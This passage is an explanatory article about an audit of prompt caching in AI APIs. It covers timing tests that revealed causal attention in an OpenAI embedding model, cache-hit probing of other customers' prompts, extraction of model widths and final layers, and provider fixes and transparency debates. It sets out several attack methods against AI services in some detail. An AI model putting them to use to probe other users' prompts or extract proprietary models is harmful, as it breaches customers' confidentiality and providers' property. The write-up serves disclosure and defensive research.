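The results for the other three embedding models in the audit, Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, Google's text-embedding-004 and Mistral Embed, are compatible with either architecture. None of these models showed caching even when the whole prompt repeated, with p-values from 0.20 to 0.91, so the researchers never ran the shared-prefix tests on them.

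By a rough calculation, negative results should change our view only a little. Ten of the 17 chat APIs in the audit showed no caching, and virtually all chat models are decoder-only. If causal embedding models behaved like these chat models, about 59 per cent of them would also show no caching. Even if every encoder showed none, a negative result would be only 1.7 times as likely for an encoder as for a causal model.

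Official documentation may not settle the matter either. Microsoft's *prompt caching* page limits the feature to models with chat, completion, responses or real-time operations, which excludes embedding models. Yet the 2024 audit detected caching in Azure's copy of text-embedding-3-small. Microsoft may have changed the service since then, or the page may cover only the caching it offers as a product feature.

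### What each observation supports

A positive result is also narrow. It concerns which tokens can influence which others, and estimating a model's width or size takes other methods.

| Observation | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Text-embedding-3-small responds faster to a shared beginning with a new ending | Causal attention, if the reuse is exact and the model is a transformer that processes the text as one sequence |
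| A new ending changes the embedding | The server does not simply return stored embeddings of similar texts |
| Fast responses to a repeated prompt return a slightly different embedding | The server probably reuses intermediate results, which an encoder would also allow when the whole prompt repeats |
| OpenAI's 2022 embedding models started from GPT models and used the last token | Causal attention was already likely, though the paper does not state it |
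| The Cohere, Google and Mistral embedding models show no caching | Almost nothing about their architecture |
| Hits save time | Nothing reliable about the number of layers, their width, the parameter count or the training |
| Gu and colleagues did not test text-embedding-3-large | No direct evidence about that model, even if OpenAI probably used a similar design |

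## What the finding means for confidentiality and disclosure

The audit of text-embedding-3-small exposed two leaks, one affecting customers and one affecting OpenAI. A stranger could check whether someone else had recently sent a text with a particular beginning, and the audit also revealed information about the model's attention pattern.

Gu and colleagues write that architecture information about a proprietary embedding model "may represent a leakage of intellectual property", and they leave it to the provider to decide how much risk to accept. But in the earlier student version, they wrote that this leak is not a privacy concern and "does not necessarily need to be mitigated", although researchers might later find more serious attacks.

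### Who could use the fact

A competitor gains little from learning which kind of attention the model uses. Causal and bidirectional attention are both well-known designs, and anyone can download embedding models of either kind and compare them. The training data, training method and weights are much harder to reproduce, and they remain secret. OpenAI's 2022 paper had also already made causal attention the likely answer. On average, a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a competitor who already thought causal attention 80 per cent likely would gain 0.72 bits.

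The model is also old; OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* gives its release date as 25 January 2024. A competitor might still want to know that a causal design was good enough for a commercial product, but OpenAI publishes the model's score on MTEB, a common benchmark for embeddings.

Customers gain even less, because they can directly measure how well the embeddings work on their own texts. The one practical lesson is to put constant text at the start of an input, where a cache can reuse it, but this helps only if the provider has caching turned on.

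An attacker who wants to learn about other customers' texts needs a shared cache, not knowledge of the architecture. The architecture could matter to someone who builds a local imitation of the model, for example to design web pages that a search engine will rank too highly, because an imitation with the right attention pattern might work slightly better. However, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, which is much more than a single fact about attention, and saw no immediate practical consequences.

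### The disclosure and OpenAI's fix

In October 2024, Gu and colleagues reported their results to all eight providers where they had detected caching. They gave the providers 60 days to respond before publication, then waited longer. To their knowledge, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing across organisations or updating their documentation. Before the paper came out, OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache across organisations.

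Keeping each user's cache separate protects customers from other users, but it doesn't hide the model's architecture. A tester can still gather the evidence by sending both the priming requests and the probe from one account, as long as the model caches prefixes for a single user.

OpenAI neither confirms nor denies the conclusion in its current documentation. *Vector embeddings*, a guide for developers, gives the embedding length, the maximum input of 8,192 tokens and the tokenizer. It also describes how OpenAI trained the model so that customers can shorten its embeddings. It does not give the attention pattern or the number of parameters. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching covers only text-generating models.

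Percy Liang, one of the paper's five authors, co-founded Together AI, which was among the audited providers and competes with several of the others. The researchers declare this interest and state that Together had no influence on the methods or results. They detected no caching at Together, a favourable result for the company, but they published their code and data so others can check it. The interest has little bearing on the result for OpenAI's embedding model.

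### What closing the leak would cost

Providers have several ways to respond, but only disabling caching closes both leaks.

| Measure | Protects customers' texts? | Hides the architecture? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each organisation | From other organisations | No | Fewer cache hits |
| Separate cache for each user | Yes | No | Fewer hits among colleagues |
| No server timings in responses | Partly | Partly | Customers lose a way to diagnose delays |
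| Delayed cache hits | Partly | Partly | Customers lose the speed-up |
| No caching | Yes | Yes, from this test | The provider repeats work |
| Publishing the architecture | No | No, it ends the secrecy | The provider gives up a small secret |

Gu and colleagues recommend giving each user a separate cache to protect prompts completely. They expect this to keep much of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send texts with the same long beginning. Shared beginnings are more common within a company whose employees all use the same instructions.

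Giving each organisation a separate cache also doesn't separate customers whom a company serves through one account, as OpenRouter did. OpenAI now lets such a company assign a different cache key to each customer, which OpenAI says helps prevent "cache-hit probing", in which someone submits likely prompts and looks for hits. The keys would not hide a model's architecture either, because a tester can prime and probe the cache under the same key.

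Removing server timings makes the test harder, but client timings were enough to detect prefix caching in the audit. A tester can also make up for a noisier signal by sending more requests.

Delaying cache hits until they take as long as misses would remove the speed-up for customers, though the provider would still save computation. For text-embedding-3-small, the delay would be several tens of milliseconds per hit on long inputs. Even then, a tester might detect the cache by comparing embeddings, because fast responses returned slightly different numbers from the usual ones. Differences between machines would make this test less reliable. To prevent detection this way, the provider would have to make hits and misses return the same numbers.

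Disabling caching removes the signal entirely but loses the savings it provides. On most of OpenAI's recent text-generating models, a customer who sends the same prefix ten times pays a total of 2.15 times the prefix's ordinary price with caching and 10 times without it. The saving is probably much smaller for embedding models, since AWS says their inputs are commonly short texts with no shared prefix. Still, the provider would give up some efficiency to protect a fact of little commercial value. It seems more sensible to publish the fact or accept that outsiders can infer it.

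### Other details that outsiders have inferred

Researchers have recovered more specific information from other APIs. In 2024, two groups independently found a way to measure a chat model's width, the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model. Carlini and colleagues published one version, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta published the other in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

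The method uses the model's final layer, which turns a vector of length h into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W g

Here g is the vector, W is the layer's table of weights and z is the list of scores, which may have 100,000 entries. Because W has only h columns, every list of scores is a combination of the same h lists. If h were 2, the scores for any third prompt would be a combination of the scores for the first two. A tester can therefore find h by collecting scores for more and more prompts until the number of independent lists stops rising.

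OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers reconstructed the full list of scores by raising a few tokens at a time into the top five and then correcting for the known bias.

Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, and OpenAI confirmed all three. Extracting the final layer, up to an unknown linear transformation, cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. They also recovered the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI asked them not to publish it. Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for that model. Their count stopped rising between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs can only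 increase the count.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the method harder or more expensive. The changes also made the APIs less useful to customers, who use biases to block unwanted words, for example. Detailed probabilities also help customers check which model they are getting. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined ways to detect a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Classifiers given only the text could not distinguish four models from their compressed versions, and were about 50 per cent accurate. Log-probabilities gave stronger evidence where available.

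This kind of inference remained possible after providers restricted access to probabilities. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, present a method called NightVision that needs only response times and the log-probability of each token the model produces. It sends thousands of strange prompts, such as mixtures of scripts and symbols, that make the next token hard to predict. It repeats them many times and keeps prompts that have all produced the same large set of tokens. NightVision then puts the log-probabilities of these tokens in a table and uses it to estimate the model's width, much as the 2024 methods did.

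The second step estimates depth, the number of layers, from the time the model takes to process long inputs:

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α

T is the response time, L the number of layers, ℓ the input length in tokens and d the width. Ellis and colleagues fit α and β on models whose design they know and then solve for L. They calculate the parameter count from L and d, assuming a design like that of Meta's Llama models.

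Across 32 open models, the average error in estimated width was 23 per cent. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10 per cent for 12. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, if the width was accurate, the estimates of depth and parameter count had average errors of up to about 53 per cent. With an error that large, the estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model could be about 4 billion or 12 billion. The researchers ran these models themselves, so the errors might be larger on a commercial service, where the hardware is unknown and traffic varies.

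The median number of tokens used was about 4 × 10¹¹ per model, which would cost $20,000 to $100,000 at the prices of the chat models in Gu and colleagues' audit. A caching test with 34 million tokens on text-embedding-3-small would cost about 68 cents at the price in OpenAI's embeddings guide, which is equivalent to 50 million tokens per dollar.

| Work | What the tester needs | What it recovers | Tested on |
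|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Response times | Evidence of causal attention | OpenAI's and Azure's APIs |
| Carlini and colleagues | Log-probabilities and biases | Exact width and the final layer | Five OpenAI models, with permission; full layer from the older ones |
| Finlayson and colleagues | Log-probabilities and biases | An estimate of width | gpt-3.5-turbo and open models |
| Ellis and colleagues | One log-probability per token, and response times | Rough width, depth and parameter count | 32 open models |

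These methods also show how one detail can help reveal another. NightVision needs the width to estimate the depth, and both to estimate the parameter count. It also assumes that the model is a decoder-only transformer, the kind of fact the caching test supplies.

Extending this to text-embedding-3-small would be speculative, though. Its API returns no token probabilities, so the first step would not work. A tester might take the default embedding length of 1,536 as the model's width. This matches babbage-002's width, but an embedding model can have a final layer that changes the length. The timing step was also unreliable for models below 3 billion parameters, where errors often exceeded 100 per cent.

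### Reasons for secrecy and for disclosure

In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for withholding GPT-4's architecture. Carlini and colleagues, who quote the report, explain that these models are expensive to train and that attacks are easier when more information is available. Google also withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2.

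Both reasons are weaker for text-embedding-3-small. This cheap model returns a list of numbers, so it cannot write harmful instructions or malicious code. A provider could reply that it cannot judge each detail separately because details can be combined, and NightVision gives this argument some support. But the same argument would justify withholding almost any technical fact, so it needs to be weighed against how much a particular fact adds.

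The case for disclosure is partly about accountability. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that transparency about AI companies supports good corporate governance, reduces harm and promotes competition. Percy Liang co-wrote both the index and the prompt caching paper. The index scores companies on 100 items, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although the researchers also made several criteria stricter.

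OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI all scored zero in the category for basic information about the model, according to Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One item in this category covers architecture together with model size, components, and types of input and output, so OpenAI probably would not earn the point by publishing the attention pattern alone. The index did not assess embedding models. The OpenAI model it covered was o3, a reasoning model, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

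Transparency rules have not clearly changed this. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act scored slightly higher than others. Most of the difference came from information about how people may use the models and what happens after release, not from technical details.

Finlayson and colleagues argue, more practically, that customers can use their method to notice when a provider changes a model without announcing it, and that knowing the width does not help a competitor copy the model or improve its own. They therefore describe the leak as a feature that providers may choose to keep. This is a good argument for letting customers verify which model they are using, but a weaker one for letting them learn the attention pattern. Prefix caching would also be a poor way to detect a changed model, because a change in caching rules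 could look the same.

Outside research also depends on what providers allow. Carlini and colleagues extracted information only from the five OpenAI models for which they had advance permission, then deleted the data from the attack. Permission lets researchers confirm results and arrange fixes safely, but it also lets a company decide which of its models outsiders examine and which results they publish. Gu and colleagues instead ran their tests first, then gave providers time to fix the problems.

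### Caching policy is a separate question

Customers have a much stronger claim to know how a provider caches their data than to know a model's architecture. Gu and colleagues call on providers to disclose their caching policies, especially who shares a cache. A company that knows its employees share a cache could create separate organisations for teams that handle confidential information, and it can do this without knowing the architecture.

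OpenAI now states that organisations do not share prompt caches, and that it may store encrypted keys and values for up to 24 hours. Its 2024 announcement also said that organisations did not share caches, but it did not list embedding models. A customer could easily have assumed that the announcement covered text-embedding-3-small, but organisations were sharing that model's cache at about that time. A useful policy would list every model it covers.

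The two kinds of disclosure overlap when a provider announces that its embedding model reuses work between texts with the same beginning and different endings, because informed readers can infer that the model's attention is probably causal. A provider that wants to keep this secret can still say who shares the cache and how long data stays there, without saying which parts of a text the cache reuses.
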